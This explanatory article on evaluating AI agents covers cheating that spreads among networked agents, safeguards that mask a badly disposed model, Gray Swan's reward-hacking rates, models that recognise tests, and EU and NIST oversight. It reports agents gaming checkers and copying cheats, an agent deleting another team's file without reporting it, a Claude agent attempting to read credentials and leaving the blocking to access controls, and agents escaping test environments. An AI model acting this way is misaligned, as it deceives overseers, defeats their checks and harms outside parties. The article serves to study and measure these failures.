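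In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. This supports the view that a model keeps its dispositions when it is used in different systems, although Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat.

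Cheating has also spread without researchers planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false ones.

Such cases don't show how much of the cheating the shared material caused. In another incident, OpenAI agents exchanged tips on an unapproved message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter planted the files and decided what each agent saw.

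### Faults that safeguards conceal

A good safeguard can make a badly disposed model look safe. Suppose the airline's agent attempts an improper refund in a share $a$ of conversations, and a check blocks a share $s$ of the attempts. The rate of improper refunds is then

$$h = a(1-s)$$

Two very different models can have the same $h$:

| | Attempts per 100,000 conversations | Share blocked | Improper refunds per 100,000 | Improper refunds if the check blocks only 90% |
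|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 100 |

The airline could run either model for years without seeing a difference in refunds. A long clean record puts an upper limit on the rate of harm in the present system, but it doesn't show what the model would do with a weaker check. That matters if the airline loosens the check to save time, gives the agent a new tool, or supplies the same model to a partner that has no check.

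Cartagena and Teixeira tested agents with and without software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. With neutral instructions, the software reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Attempts at forbidden calls did not detectably fall, although the study could have missed a reduction of less than about 10 points. Someone who measured only leaks might have attributed the improvement to the model rather than the software.

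In one of the transcripts, Claude relied on such a safeguard. It identified a request as an attempt to manipulate it and wrote that it should not help bypass security, but then tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The software blocked the calls in that run, but they would have succeeded without it. Such a system is fragile if the company has relaxed its access controls because it trusts the model.

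A company can find some hidden faults by counting blocked attempts as well as completed harms. Cartagena and Teixeira found that silently recording the calls did not detectably change the models' behaviour.

However, a log records only attempts that the agent had the opportunity to make, so it can't show how an agent without a refund tool would use one. The airline can learn this only by giving the agent the tool in a closed test environment, with invented customers and without the usual check.

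Concealed faults don't always make a system unsafe. If the check is a simple rule in code that nobody plans to remove, the airline can reasonably use model B, but it should know that it is relying on the check and test the check accordingly.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Since December 1, 2026, companies choosing a model have been able to compare cheating rates in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security startup Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report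 this.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, which is good evidence that models differ in how readily they cheat. Smaller gaps are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank could easily change. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

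The rates don't directly predict how often an agent will cheat at a particular company. An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If half of the tasks a company gives its agent resemble that scenario, the agent would cheat on about 10% of its tasks. A company whose tasks never resemble it might see no cheating.

The test set-up also affects the rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. The strictest version listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although stricter instructions increased cheating in four models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models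 for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Gray Swan's low figures came from different tasks, so neither result contradicts them.

Cheating also inflates end-to-end scores. With the basic instructions, the models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. The researchers suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how common such requests are in real use:

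$$\text{exposure} = (1-\text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times as high for sexual content (15.2% versus 2.2%). Requests for sexual content were also over a hundred times as common. Multiplying failure rate by frequency gives an estimated exposure of about 1 in 90,000 conversations for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content. (The paper's table lists 0.12% for sexual content, but its formula gives 0.9%, or about 1 in 110.) Exposure doesn't include severity, so these estimates don't show that sexual content was the more serious problem.

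User reports can show agent failures that a benchmark leaves out. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. A language model classified 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 17.2% as destructive actions, and rated 3.4% of them severe. The collection can suggest scenarios for future tests, but it can't provide a rate to compare with Gray Swan's because nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each report.

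### Models that recognise a test

A score is a poor stand-in for behaviour in deployment if the model can tell that someone is testing it. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of its test runs as tests. It misbehaves at rate $b_1$ when it recognises a test and $b_0$ when it doesn't. Its measured rate is

$$r\,b_1 + (1-r)\,b_0$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test ($b_1$) and 10% of the time when it does not ($b_0$). If it recognises half of the tests, it misbehaves in 5.5% of them. A new version that recognises 90% of the tests misbehaves in only 1.9%. Both versions still misbehave 10% of the time in ordinary use, where neither thinks it is being tested, so the lower score does not reflect safer behaviour. A company's past record of scores and outcomes may not reveal the problem, because older models may have recognised fewer tests.

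Experiments show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being in a test.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open-weight models, separates whether a model detects a test from whether its behaviour then changes. If a model detects a test but behaves as it otherwise would, its score is still valid. A model might also react to the format of test questions without recognising that it is being tested, which would make its score a poor guide to ordinary use.

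Models can also behave worse when they think they are being tested. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Evaluators therefore can't assume that every model behaves better in tests and adjust scores accordingly.

Evaluators can make tests harder for an agent to recognise by building them from real requests, with realistic files and tools. They can then compare the results with the agent's behaviour in deployment. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends using evidence from deployment to correct earlier tests. For example, a company might find that AI-written code works but that users often misunderstand and misapply it. The company could then test whether the code is easy to read as well as whether it runs.

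### Who has to produce the evidence

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on models and systems. Suppliers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to the businesses that build on them. Suppliers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can conduct its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model's sale, and fine the supplier up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

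The duties for high-risk systems cover much more of what happens in use. The supplier of a system for screening job applicants, for example, must test it for that purpose, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. The employer must assign competent people to oversee it. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

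For now, the Act requires much more evidence about models than about the systems built on them. Some gaps will remain even after 2028. For example, an airline's rebooking agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require the airline to show how well the agent works for travellers.

The Commission may soon have to apply the rules for models to failures that involved more than a model. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems. In Anthropic's case, both the test set-up and the models were at fault. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act would not govern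 some of the riskiest systems a developer runs, even when those systems harm outsiders.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining different kinds of evidence in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which tests applications at three levels. *Model testing* checks how an application responds to prepared requests. In *red-teaming*, people try to make it break its rules, and in *field testing*, people use it in more ordinary conditions. In one pilot scenario, an application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot.

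For an airline's agent, model testing could check whether it knows the refund rules, red-teaming could check whether a determined customer can talk it into breaking them, and field testing could show whether ordinary travellers understand its answers. Large differences between the results would help locate faults, since an agent that passes the first two tests but fails the third probably has a problem with how people use it. But a field test of ordinary size would miss rare harms and faults that the safeguards conceal. NIST warns that evaluators of capable models need to look for loopholes in their tasks, since a model may have learned to exploit them in training.

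ARIA is a research programme, so no company has to take part. Testing of this kind is also expensive. Weidinger and colleagues note that one run of Stanford's HELM benchmark on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone, and included no field testing. They also recommend incident reporting, as in medicine, where reports of side effects revealed that a COVID-19 vaccine could inflame the heart and led to new dosage advice for boys and young men.

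Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have little reason to build the strongest possible attack with their own model, because they might have to admit that they are releasing something they can't make safe, so outside groups should lead such tests. An outside group can attack a model without the developer's help, but it can't see how often the airline's refund check blocks an attempt unless the airline shares its logs.
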